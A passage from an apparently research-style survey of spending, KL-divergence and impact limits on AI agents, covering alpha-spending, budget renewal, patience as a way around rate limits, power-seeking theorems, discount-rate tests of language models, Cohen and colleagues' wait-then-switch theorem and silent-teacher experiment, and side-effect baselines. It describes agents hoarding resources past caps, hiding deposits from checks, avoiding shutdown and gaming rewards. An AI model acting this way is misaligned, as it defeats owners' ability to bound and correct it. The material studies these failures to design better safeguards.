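With this protection, the agents finished far fewer tasks on their own. At the 5% limit, the new gate stopped almost every Qwen3 run. Qwen2.5 completed 17% of tasks without handing over to a human when it ran with a variant of the gate that had nearly identical results, compared with 44% with no gate.

The guarantee also covers only one run at a time, and only on average. If each run has a 5% chance of harm and the runs are independent, the chance of harm in at least one of 20 runs is 64%.

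### Spreading a finite budget over unlimited time

An agent can keep acting forever on a finite budget if its daily allowance shrinks fast enough. The allowances have to form a series with a finite sum. An allowance proportional to 1/t on day t shrinks too slowly, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, the sum of 1/t², is π²/6, or about 1.645. Dividing $3,000 by this number gives the first day's allowance, and dividing that by t² gives the allowance for day t:

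| Day | Allowance |
|---|---|
| 1 | $1,824 |
| 2 | $456 |
| 10 | $18 |
| 30 | $2.03 |
| 100 | 18 cents |

The money never runs out, but the agent receives 94% of it in the first ten days, and only $60 remains for all the time after day 30. From day 14, the daily allowance is too small to cover a $10 task. Saving unspent allowances would help a little, but the agent still couldn't complete more than 300 such tasks. The schedule avoids the earlier proof's conclusion only if the agent can keep finding worthwhile tasks that cost less and less.

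This is rarely possible with money, but it is possible with probability, which has no smallest unit. Statisticians have used schedules like this for years to control errors in a stream of experiments. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) describes how technology companies run tens of thousands of randomised experiments a year to compare versions of their products. Each experiment tests whether a change had an effect, and the tester chooses a level, which is the probability of declaring an effect when there is none. If a company runs 100 independent tests of changes that have no effect, each at a level of 5%, it has a 99.4% chance of at least one false discovery.

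The lifetime-budget solution is called alpha-spending. The tester fixes a total error probability, say 5%, and gives each test a significance level so that the levels sum to at most 5%, however many tests there are. This keeps the probability of ever making a false discovery at or below 5%. But the tests become so strict that they miss real effects. Robertson and colleagues note that the probability of declaring an effect tends to zero as the tests go on. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) calls this "alpha-death", the established name.

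With the 1/t² schedule, the first test has a level of 3% and the hundredth about 3 in a million. Suppose a real effect is three times the standard error (the typical random error of its estimate) and each test is one-sided. The first test then detects the effect 87% of the time, the tenth 33% and the hundredth only 6%. If an agent had to prove each risky action safe at these levels, after a few months it would hardly ever get permission to act.

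A slower schedule postpones the decline. *Online multiple testing with super-uniformity reward* (2021) follows earlier work in using levels proportional to 1/t^1.6. For the $3,000 budget, this would mean about $1,312 on day 1, $33 on day 10 and 83 cents on day 100. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019) shows that exponents closer to 1 lead to more detections in the long run, but do worse if testing stops early because they leave so much for later. An owner who knows roughly how long the agent will run should therefore plan for that length rather than for an endless run.

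Another response is to let the budget grow. In alpha-investing, each test uses up some of the error budget and each discovery restores some, so testing can continue indefinitely as long as discoveries keep coming. The guarantee is weaker because these methods control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of discoveries that are false. If that share is 5%, a tester with 1,000 discoveries can expect about 50 false ones, and more as discoveries accumulate.

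A tester who can earn back error budget may build up a large one after a run of successes, then make a string of bad decisions without breaking the overall limit. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017) call this "piggybacking" in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*. An AI agent whose allowance grew with its record of good behaviour could do the same. A tester with few discoveries may instead run out of budget permanently.

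Ramdas and colleagues propose to fix both problems with a decaying memory. They add a discount factor to the definition of the false discovery rate, so that recent discoveries count for more than old ones and old successes gradually stop offsetting new mistakes. A tester that has used up its error budget can abstain for a while and start again. This method controls only the recent error rate and doesn't limit the number of false discoveries over the tester's lifetime. It makes endless testing possible by replacing a lifetime budget with something closer to a rate limit.

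### Renewal after review

The laboratory's owner can also give the agent a fixed budget, let it work until the money runs out, review what it did and decide whether to grant another. This turns an endless operation into a series of bounded runs. Aminof and colleagues describe planning similarly, as a cycle in which a system receives a goal, makes a plan, carries it out and repeats. Each run can have its own finite specification, such as "spend at most $3,000 and leave no accepted order unfilled". Whether the service continues then depends on the reviewer as well as the agent.

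The owner gives up a fixed limit on the agent's lifetime spending. After m grants of B, the agent can have spent up to mB, and if the reviewer never stops approving grants, the total has no limit. Risk also accumulates across runs. If each run has an independent 1% chance of a serious failure, twelve runs have an 11% chance of at least one. A review can reduce that risk only if it finds problems that the next run would otherwise repeat.

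The remaining protection depends on the quality of the review. Suppose a fault wastes every budget of size B in full once it appears, and each review has an independent probability d of catching it. The expected loss is then B/d. With a $3,000 budget, this is $3,750 if the reviewer catches the fault 80% of the time and $30,000 if the reviewer catches it 10% of the time. If the reviewer approves everything, the loss grows for as long as the agent runs.

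If the agent can ask for more money as soon as it runs out, a hurried reviewer might approve five grants in a day. Requiring at least 30 days between grants limits total spending by day t to B(1 + t/30), which has the same form as the token-bucket bound. If grants are automatic, this is the only limit on spending. The owner can restore a lifetime limit by fixing the number of grants in advance. With ten grants of $3,000, the agent can complete at most 3,000 tasks at $10 each, and then the service ends.

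## Theory: when patience can replace resources

An agent that can spend only $100 a day can't make a large purchase today, but it may be able to save for one. Whether it chooses to save depends on how much weight it gives to later results. The discount factor β applies to results as it does to costs, so a result worth V today is worth βⁿV if it arrives in n days. An agent whose β is close to 1 is patient.

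### The cost of waiting a year

Suppose the laboratory's purchasing agent can carry over any allowance it doesn't spend. A project that costs $36,500 then takes 365 days of saving. If the agent's daily discount factor is 0.999, the project keeps 0.999³⁶⁵, or 69%, of its value. If the factor is 0.99, the project keeps less than 3%.

The agent also gives up the ordinary purchases it could have made in the meantime. Let v be the value of what $100 buys on an ordinary day. Over n days those purchases are worth v(1 − βⁿ)/(1 − β) at the start, so saving for a project of value V is better only if

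V > v(β⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − β)

| Daily discount factor | Same rate per year, continuously compounded | Value left after 365 days | How much more the project must be worth than 365 ordinary purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 3.7% | 96% | 1.02 times |
| 0.999 | 37% | 69% | 1.21 times |
| 0.99 | 367% | 2.6% | 10.5 times |

Suppose a cap means that an agent must save for a year to fund a project worth 50% more than the purchases it displaces. An agent with a discount factor of 0.999 will save for the project, but one with a discount factor of 0.99 won't.

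An agent's discount factor also affects how large a project it will save for. Suppose no project is worth more than twice the purchases it displaces. At a factor of 0.99, the agent will save for at most 124 days, which limits it to projects of about $12,400. At 0.999, the limit is about $125,000. Halving the daily allowance halves both dollar limits. An agent that doesn't discount has no such limit, however low the allowance.

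### What waiting requires

The agent needs a way to save up. Neither the $100 daily cap nor a $100 token bucket lets unspent allowance build up past $100, so neither permits a single payment of $36,500. But the agent may be able to store what it buys, for example by paying deposits to a supplier, topping up prepaid computing credit or collecting parts one at a time.

If the store loses 5% of its value each day, like the laboratory's chemicals, it levels off at $2,000 and the agent never reaches $36,500. With a 0.1% daily loss, the agent gets there in 454 days instead of 365. Compound growth would shorten the wait.

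The agent also has to stick to its plan. An agent that works in weekly sessions must read its notes each week and decide again to keep saving. If it has a 2% chance of dropping the plan in each new session, the chance that the plan lasts 52 sessions is 35%. The plan can also fail if the seller withdraws the product or raises the price, or if someone spends the balance on something else or switches the agent off.

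These last risks have the same effect as impatience. If the project has an independent probability p of becoming impossible each day, waiting n days multiplies its expected value by a further (1 − p)ⁿ. The agent's effective discount factor is therefore β(1 − p). At p = 1%, even a perfectly patient agent can expect only 2.6% of the project's value after a year.

Regular checks for hoarded resources give the owner some control even if the owner doesn't know how patient the agent is. Suppose the owner checks for unexplained deposits every month and has a 50% chance of noticing them each time. If the checks are independent, the chance that a hoard survives twelve of them is 1 in 4,096. The agent will probably lose anything it saves, so it has little reason to start saving if it expects the checks. If the agent hides its deposits in a way that every check misses, the checks are not independent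 and the calculation fails.

Money isn't the only thing worth waiting for, since an unusual event may also loosen the limit an agent works under.

### Patient households

Economists have long suspected that patience leads to wealth. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey conjectured that a society whose members differed in patience would split into two classes, with the more patient having all they could want and the less patient living at subsistence level. Robert Becker proved a version of this in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Households* (1980). His households live forever, earn wages, discount the future at different constant rates and can't borrow against future wages. In the steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages alone.

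A household keeps saving while the return on capital is higher than its discount rate, and the return falls as capital accumulates. If the most patient household discounts at 3% a year and the next at 5%, the return settles at 3%. That is below the second household's discount rate, so it spends its savings until none are left.

The outcome depends on the rules about debt. *Pareto-Optima for a Generalized Ramsey Model* (2019) computed a related economy in which four households differed only in patience. When default was allowed, the most patient household seemed to dominate, taking on high debt and consuming the most. In the version without default, the least patient household also held capital in every period.

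A rate-limited agent's daily allowance corresponds to the wage in Becker's model. Becker's households accumulate wealth because their savings earn a return, but a deposit with a chemical supplier normally earns none. The result therefore suggests a problem mainly for agents that can invest outside the ledger. It describes the economy's long-run equilibrium but not how long the economy takes to get there, which matters to someone deciding whether to run an agent for six months.

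### What theorems about optimal agents prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked which actions are best for most possible goals. They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and measured it as the best result an agent could get, averaged over many reward functions.

A small example shows why the discount factor matters. An agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a dead end, where it must stay. The right path leads to a junction with three more dead ends. Each place has an independent random reward from the same distribution. If the agent cares only about its next step (a discount factor of 0), the two paths are equally likely to be better. If it cares only about the long-run average (a factor of 1), it wants the best of the four dead ends, which is on the right three times out of four.

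Turner and colleagues' general results follow this pattern, but they differ in which discount factors they cover:

- Some theorems hold at every discount factor. They require strict symmetries, in which the options after one action include an exact copy of the options after the other, and few realistic environments have these.
- A broader theorem covers only a factor of 1. It implies that agents maximising their long-run average reward tend to avoid being shut down, because shutdown is a single dead end and staying active leaves many outcomes open.
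- For factors close to 1, they conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They did not prove this.

The conjecture bears most directly on saving under a rate limit. Its claim about "most" reward assignments means that if we reshuffle any assignment of rewards to outcomes in every possible way, at least as many versions favour the side with more options as favour the other. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't pick rewards by shuffling, so this count isn't the probability that a real agent seeks power.

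*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resources explicitly. Its agent divides them among the regions of a universe and judges a plan only by the final state. Some actions eventually return more resources than they use, as when solar panels generate more energy than it took to build them. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in some region, and such actions there would yield resources that let it achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them. Then every optimal plan takes resources from that region.

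This model has no discounting, so a plan of a million steps is as good as a plan of ten if both end in the same state. Discounting can reverse the conclusion. For example, suppose a solar panel takes a year to repay its cost and then lasts forever. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, all its future output is worth only about 100 days of output today, so an agent wouldn't build it. With a factor of 0.999, the output is worth about 1,000 days, so the agent would build it.

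One objection is that these theorems describe perfect optimisers. Turner and colleagues caution that trained systems are rarely optimal, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that their model can't predict when an agent with limited abilities would start to behave this way. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* criticises the whole family of results. Turner's 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, partly answers the objection about optimality by extending the theorems to a wide range of decision procedures that aren't optimal.

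The other objection, which is harder to answer with a theorem, is that the results assume an agent has a fixed discount factor. A language model acquires its behaviour from text and training, so nobody has to have chosen a discount factor for it, and it may not have a stable one.

### How patient language models are

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the patience of 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Each model had to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers raised the larger sum in small steps, asked each question 20 times and swapped the order of the options in half of the repetitions. They then found the annual interest rate that best fitted each model's choices.

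The overall rates ran from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some models' rates changed with the length of the delay:

| Model | Implied annual rate, 1-month delay | 1-year delay | 5-year delay | Value left after a year, at the 1-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 4.4% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 95% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 95% |
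| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 89% |

All of these imply more patience than a daily discount factor of 0.999, which corresponds to about 37% a year. If an agent were equally patient in spending its allowance, a cap of $100 a day would delay a year-long project but not stop it.

The choices were fairly consistent. A single rate fitted the choices of all but one model well, and the fit tended to be better for newer models. When Fish and colleagues gave the user one of 36 names in the prompt, differences between models explained 97.9% of the variation in the results, and the name had no significant effect.

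But the models were advising someone about money, and a rate of 4% or 5% is roughly what a finance textbook would recommend. The test may measure knowledge of interest rates more than willingness to wait. In one trial Gemini 3 Pro Preview turned down $105 in a month, saying that cash is useful now and $5 isn't worth the trouble, which is also ordinary advice. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reports that one model denied having preferences of its own and said its answers came from an estimate of how impatient people usually are. Models' explanations of their own answers are weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the possibility that the test mostly measures knowledge.

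A study of savings advice has a similar ambiguity. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write requests for financial advice, then simulated the lifetimes of people who followed GPT-5.2's answers. The advice implied an unusually high discount factor. It also relied on rules of thumb, such as fixed withdrawals in retirement, which left people spending too little of their savings. Following rules like these can look like extreme patience even when it doesn't involve weighing the present against the future.

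Other tests found less patience or less order:

- Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire for people and found that models discounted three to eight times less steeply than humans. If we extend their curves to a year, the models keep roughly 40% to 60% of a reward's value and humans 17%. Step-by-step reasoning made a model with 4 billion parameters less patient and one with 8 billion more patient.
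- *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models sums of up to about $85 and varied both the delay and the premium for waiting. Most models' choices, including those of several reasoning models, didn't fit normal discounting.
- *Utility Engineering* (2025) compared $1,000 now with other sums after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. The analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

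An agent with a hyperbolic discount curve may prefer to save when the choice is far off but prefer to spend when it arrives. At the human rate in Rios-Sialer and colleagues' study, the agent would choose $100 now over $120 in 30 days, but if both dates were a year later, it would choose the $120. It would therefore plan to save next year, then spend the money when the time came.

These questionnaires involve one decision, whereas saving under a rate limit takes a new decision every day. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) came closer to repeated decisions with a version of the marshmallow test, in which children could eat one sweet now or wait for two. Every simulated minute, for about 20 minutes, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose to wait or to take one point and leave. An agent that waited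 to the end earned two points.

In 19,200 runs, 75.9% of agents waited to the end, and about half of the failures came at the first step. At any given minute, the odds of giving in were 66 times as high for agents told they were children as for agents told they were adults. When Manakina and colleagues removed both the assigned ages and the assigned cravings, nearly all agents waited. Requiring agents to question themselves before each choice raised the odds of giving in by 42%, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

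The minutes were only labels in the text, and the model is small. Still, a line in its prompt changed whether it was patient or impatient, so an owner can't look up a model's discount factor and rely on it. When setting a cap, it is safer to assume that the agent may be patient, because many models are patient in the tests where their choices are most consistent.

### Falling prices and fixed budgets

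An agent with a lifetime budget gets no additional allowance by waiting. Waiting can still help if prices fall, because the same dollars then buy more.

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) made the original argument in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. Suppose a fixed sum buys a computer that is twice as fast every 18 months. A job that takes N months on today's machine then takes a total of

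s + N × 2^(−s/18)

months if the buyer waits s months before purchasing. A 60-month job finishes in about 48 months if the buyer does nothing for the first 22 and then runs it in 26. Waiting helps only with jobs that would take more than 18/ln 2, or about 26, months on today's machine.

The price of using AI models has fallen much faster than that. The research group Epoch AI (2025) reported in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year.

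At those rates, $3,000 held for a year would buy computing that had cost $27,000 if prices fell ninefold, or $120,000 if they fell fortyfold. Even an impatient agent might wait for that. If value is proportional to computing, an agent with a daily discount factor of 0.99 loses by waiting a year at the ninefold rate but roughly breaks even at the fortyfold rate. With a factor of 0.999, waiting multiplies the discounted value by about 6 at the ninefold rate and 28 at the fortyfold rate.

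Falling prices may help a patient agent less than these figures suggest. The figures track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, and the price of the most capable model may not fall as well. The steepest declines were recent and may not last. Doubling an agent's compute also rarely doubles what it achieves.

A budget in dollars limits what the owner pays but not how much computing the agent eventually does, because prices can fall while the agent waits. The owner can instead cap computing directly, for example in processor-hours, though that cap will also slowly loosen as chips and software improve. Another option is to make the money expire. If it expires after 90 days and prices fall fortyfold a year, waiting lets the agent buy at most 2.5 times as much computing.

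The most extreme version of this argument concerns civilisations. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, start from Landauer's principle that the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature. Because the universe is cooling, they argue that a civilisation that stored its energy until the far future could do about 10³⁰ times as much computing with it. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply in *Comment on 'The Aestivation Hypothesis for Resolving Fermi's Paradox'* that this assumes a computer can dispose of its waste entropy only into the cosmic background. The universe already contains vast systems far from maximum entropy, which a computer can use to erase bits at any time, and waiting doesn't increase the number of bits they can erase. If they are right, the gain disappears. The argument from falling prices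 doesn't depend on this dispute.

### Making agents short-sighted

If patience lets an agent get around a rate limit, a designer might try to make the agent impatient, most simply by instructing it to be. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) gives bargaining agents a discount factor in the prompt and treats it as a design choice, separate from the patience of the business each agent represents. Models can follow such instructions within limits. When Fish and colleagues specified an annual rate between 1% and 20%, the 15 models they tested chose correctly 94% to 100% of the time. They didn't test the far higher rate, perhaps several hundred per cent, that would be needed to discourage a year-long project.

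A deadline is easier to state than a discount rate, but models do not always follow one. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, still chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time.

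Rios-Sialer and colleagues also added a vector associated with long-term or short-term answers to Qwen3-4B's internal activity while the model ran. At the best setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, and reversing the vector made short-term answers more likely. Stronger settings degraded the text. The effect is modest and was measured on brief answers. The researchers leave agents that act over many turns to future work.

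During training, a designer can also base each action's reward on an overseer's judgement of whether it is a good step, and never on what happens later, as *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The agent then has no training incentive to set up a distant payoff that the overseer wouldn't approve of. It also won't learn useful long-term strategies whose value the overseer can't see.

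Lowering the discount factor in training isn't enough by itself. Turner shows that incentives can carry over from one discount rate to another if the reward changes too. For example, if each day's reward rises with the agent's bank balance, even an agent that cares only about today will save.

Short-sightedness also makes an agent worse at ordinary work. Suppose the laboratory's agent can spend $500 on maintenance now to prevent a $1,000 repair in 180 days. At a daily discount factor of 0.999, avoiding the repair is worth $835 today, so the agent pays for the maintenance. At 0.99, it is worth only $164, so the agent lets the equipment break. An owner who mainly fears hoarding can cap deposits and let unspent allowance expire instead of making the agent short-sighted. The agent then can't save for a legitimate $5,000 instrument, but it still maintains the equipment.

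## Experiments: per-step and whole-run limits on departing from a baseline

The laboratory's purchasing agent could spend less than $100 a day and still do things no employee would, such as threatening a supplier to get a discount. The owner can guard against this by capping how far the agent departs from a baseline, such as a trusted employee's usual behaviour or the state of the laboratory before the agent arrived. This cap, too, can apply to each step or to the whole run.

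### Measuring departure from a trusted policy

Developers of language models commonly measure departure from a reference, called the base policy, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each action the agent takes, we divide the agent's probability of taking it by the base policy's, then take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of this number over the agent's own choices. It measures how much evidence the agent's actions give an observer, on average, that they came from the agent and not from the base policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

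If an agent always does something that the base policy would do with probability p, the cost is ln(1/p):

| Base policy's probability | Cost of doing it for certain |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.7 nats |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 nats |
| 1 in 22,000 | 10 nats |
| 1 in 485 million | 20 nats |
| Zero | infinite |

Over a run, the agent's total KL divergence from the base policy equals the expected sum of its divergences at each step. An owner can cap the divergence per step, like a rate limit, or in total, like a cumulative budget. An agent with a finite budget can never do anything that the base policy would never do.

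Suppose that at every step the base policy has a 1 in 22,000 chance of falling into a bad habit, which it would then continue. A cap of 0.05 nats per step lets the agent raise that chance to about 1.1%. Over 256 steps, the agent would have a 94% chance of picking up the habit, compared with 1.2% for the base policy. A total budget of 1 nat for the same 256 steps would limit the chance to 37%.

Training methods often penalize each nat of divergence from the baseline instead of capping the divergence. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), which concerns agents that use websites, subtracts such a penalty at each step and sums the penalties over an episode. An agent can still diverge by any total amount if the reward is large enough to outweigh the penalties. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) shows that a policy's shortfall from the best policy equals the penalty per nat times the KL divergence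 between them, summed over the steps. A policy that differs from the best one by 0.01 nats at every step therefore falls ten times as far short over 1,000 steps as over 100.

### A theorem about waiting

In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues studied whether a total KL budget can stop an agent from exploiting a flawed reward. They considered rewards that an agent could maximise only by doing something terrible, such as seizing control of the reward system. A trusted person would never do this, so a budget measured from that person's policy would rule it out. But developers have only a model trained to imitate that policy.

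An agent can have a small KL divergence from the imitator and a large one from the person being imitated. Suppose an employee never deletes the order history, but the imitator has seen only a few months of the employee's work and gives deletion a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the employee. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) has the same problem. It cites a proof that closeness to an expert's policy limits the difference in expected cost, but the agent can't calculate its divergence from the expert because it doesn't have the expert's policy. Demonstrations let it calculate only the divergence in the other direction, from the expert to the agent.

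Cohen and colleagues' theorem concerns an idealised imitator known as Solomonoff induction. It considers every theory of the person's behaviour that a computer program could express. A theory whose program is L bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so simpler theories get more weight, and the imitator then shifts weight towards the theories that predict the person's actions well. The proof has four steps:

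1. Take any theory of how the person behaves. Build a second theory in which the person behaves the same way until some event E happens, and from then on pursues the agent's reward almost optimally.
2. The second theory needs a longer program, by Δ bits. The extra code describes the event, the reward and the level of reward to aim for. The second theory's starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the first's.
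3. Until E happens, the two theories make identical predictions, so no amount of data can favour one over the other.
4. When E happens for the first time, the imitator still gives near-optimal reward-seeking a probability of at least 2^(−Δ). An agent that switches to it at that moment pays at most Δ bits (0.69Δ nats) for the whole of the remaining run.

If Δ were 30 bits, the switch would use at most 21 nats, no matter when it happened or how long the run lasted afterward. But one part of Δ depends on the history so far, through a number that combines the target reward with the imitator's probability for that history. Cohen and colleagues point out that the target can be adjusted to make this number simple, perhaps at some loss of reward.

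The agent uses none of its budget while it imitates the base policy, so a patient enough agent can wait for a suitable event and still have the whole budget for the switch. The event can be ordinary. One of the proofs uses only the arrival of a particular time step. The millionth step, for example, is unprecedented but easy to describe. More training data hardly helps, because the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An owner therefore can't safely loosen the budget much as the imitator improves.

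A per-step cap would prevent the agent from departing from the baseline by 21 nats in a single step. But if the imitator still assigns a small probability to switching at later steps, the cap only delays the switch, as with the bad habit above.

The theorem proves that a policy of this kind exists and departs little from the baseline, but it doesn't prove that training would find it. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and a real network might rule out strange behaviour that the ideal reasoner keeps open. Cohen and colleagues reply that the ideal represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about systems that come closer to it.

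### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, wrote the student's lines and served as the teacher's base policy. A small sentiment model scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

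The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per nat of KL divergence from the baseline, but couldn't find a value that worked. Once the agent discovered a high-reward strategy, the penalty was too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to stop this kept the agent from learning anything. They then built a network that keeps the KL divergence for the whole conversation within a budget. Before each token, the network sets the share of the remaining budget to use. Because KL divergence is an average, this caps the expected total, not the total in every conversation. They kept three training runs with a budget of 20 nats and three with 10, after discarding a fourth 10-nat run that had learned poorly.

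With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. It used much of the budget in its first few turns to make silence likely. Once the transcript contained several blank turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so staying silent used very little of the budget. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded replies into the conversation and essentially drew on the budget only once. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it still used nearly all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

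A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to an anxious student. If so, the agent had moved further from human behaviour than from the model that imitates it. They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts:

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
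|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | base model, 85% | base model, 71% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | base model, 89% | base model, 96% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat agent, 82% | 10-nat agent, 86% |

In the experiment most relevant to long runs, Cohen and colleagues retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average allowance per token. The 10-nat agents gave empty responses about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents gave them more often. A longer conversation leaves more time after the switch. A budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens and one of 20 nats over 512 both average 0.039 nats per token, yet the second produced far more empty responses. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider the total KL divergence rather than the amount per token.

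This is good evidence that a low average can hide a lasting change, but weaker evidence for the theorem. The teacher didn't wait for an unprecedented event, and silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, so the experiment didn't test whether high-reward behaviour tends to be simple. It also covered only one task and one model, which is much weaker than today's best. The conference version, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), still describes the experiment only as evidence that the theory is plausibly relevant in practice.

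The 10-nat agents also show that a total budget can work if it is smaller than the amount needed to make the switch, but an owner doesn't know that amount beforehand.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator instead of the budget. Their "pessimistic" imitator keeps a set of theories of the person that are still plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the correct theory is in the set, this probability never exceeds the probability that the person would take the action. Any agent within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is then within 10 nats of the person too. Where the theories disagree, the probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a human for help.

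An earlier theorem limits how often this happens by showing that the cube of the probability of asking, summed over all time steps, is finite. Requests therefore become rarer, but their total may still grow without limit. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy the theorem and produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the pessimistic imitator, so the proposal remains untested. Cohen and colleagues also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit an agent with superhuman abilities. Readers discussed this limitation on LessWrong in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. One argued that people can sensibly reward an outcome such as a cure for malaria even if achieving it takes steps no person would think of. Another argued that if we can extrapolate from past rewards to new situations, we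 can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. A third suggestion was to compare summaries of whole conversations as well as single tokens. A teacher who never speaks would presumably stand out in a summary, although nobody in the discussion had tested this.

### Small changes to the world

KL divergence measures how far an agent's choices differ from a reference, but an owner may care more about the effects of those choices. An impact penalty reduces the agent's reward based on how far the world has moved from a baseline state.

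Suppose we measure this with a true distance, for which a direct route is never longer than a detour. If the world passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T and no step moves it by more than ε, then

d(s₀, s_T) ≤ d(s₀, s₁) + d(s₁, s₂) + … + d(s_(T−1), s_T) ≤ Tε

An agent that may change the laboratory's temperature by at most 0.1°C a day can move it by 10°C in 100 days, but only if it makes the full change in the same direction every day. If it alternates between warming and cooling the room by 0.1°C, the temperature ends where it began, even though the sizes of the daily changes still add up to 10°C.

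An owner can cap either the total size of the changes or the distance from the starting temperature. A lifetime cap on the total also limits the distance, but it eventually stops the agent from adjusting the temperature. A cap on the distance lets the agent keep working indefinitely within a fixed range, much like a cap on the stock of chemicals.

*Towards a New Impact Measure*, a forum post by Turner, uses the inequality above to argue that dividing a plan into finer steps can only raise its total penalty. KL divergence isn't a true distance, as the example of the deleted order history shows, but its per-step values still add up because the probability of a sequence is the product of its step-by-step probabilities, and logarithms turn products into sums.

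### Three baselines

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

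Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents with a starting-state baseline took it off the belt to stop the person from eating it. The researchers call this **interference**. It occurred with both penalties that are sensitive to the size of a change. Relative reachability measures how much harder it has become to reach other states of the world, and attainable utility measures how much the agent's ability to achieve various other goals has changed. Agents with either of the other baselines left the sushi on the belt.

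In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so with the inaction baseline an intact vase counts as a continuing departure. Many agents with this baseline took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put it back to break, which is called **offsetting**. Some versions avoided this. One of them penalised only irreversible losses, and taking a vase off a belt is reversible. No agent with the stepwise baseline put the vase back.

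Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, found the same pattern when they changed only the baseline of an attainable-utility penalty. The agents in this table could plan nine steps ahead:

| Baseline | Leaves a moving pallet alone | Keeps the rescued vase safe | Leaves its off-switch working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | no | yes | no |
| Inaction | yes | no | yes |
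| Stepwise | yes | yes | yes |

All three also avoided pushing a crate into a corner and bumping into a person. Each test isolates one bad incentive, which makes the failures easy to interpret. But the episodes lasted at most 20 steps, too few to show how small changes add up over months.

### What a stepwise baseline forgets

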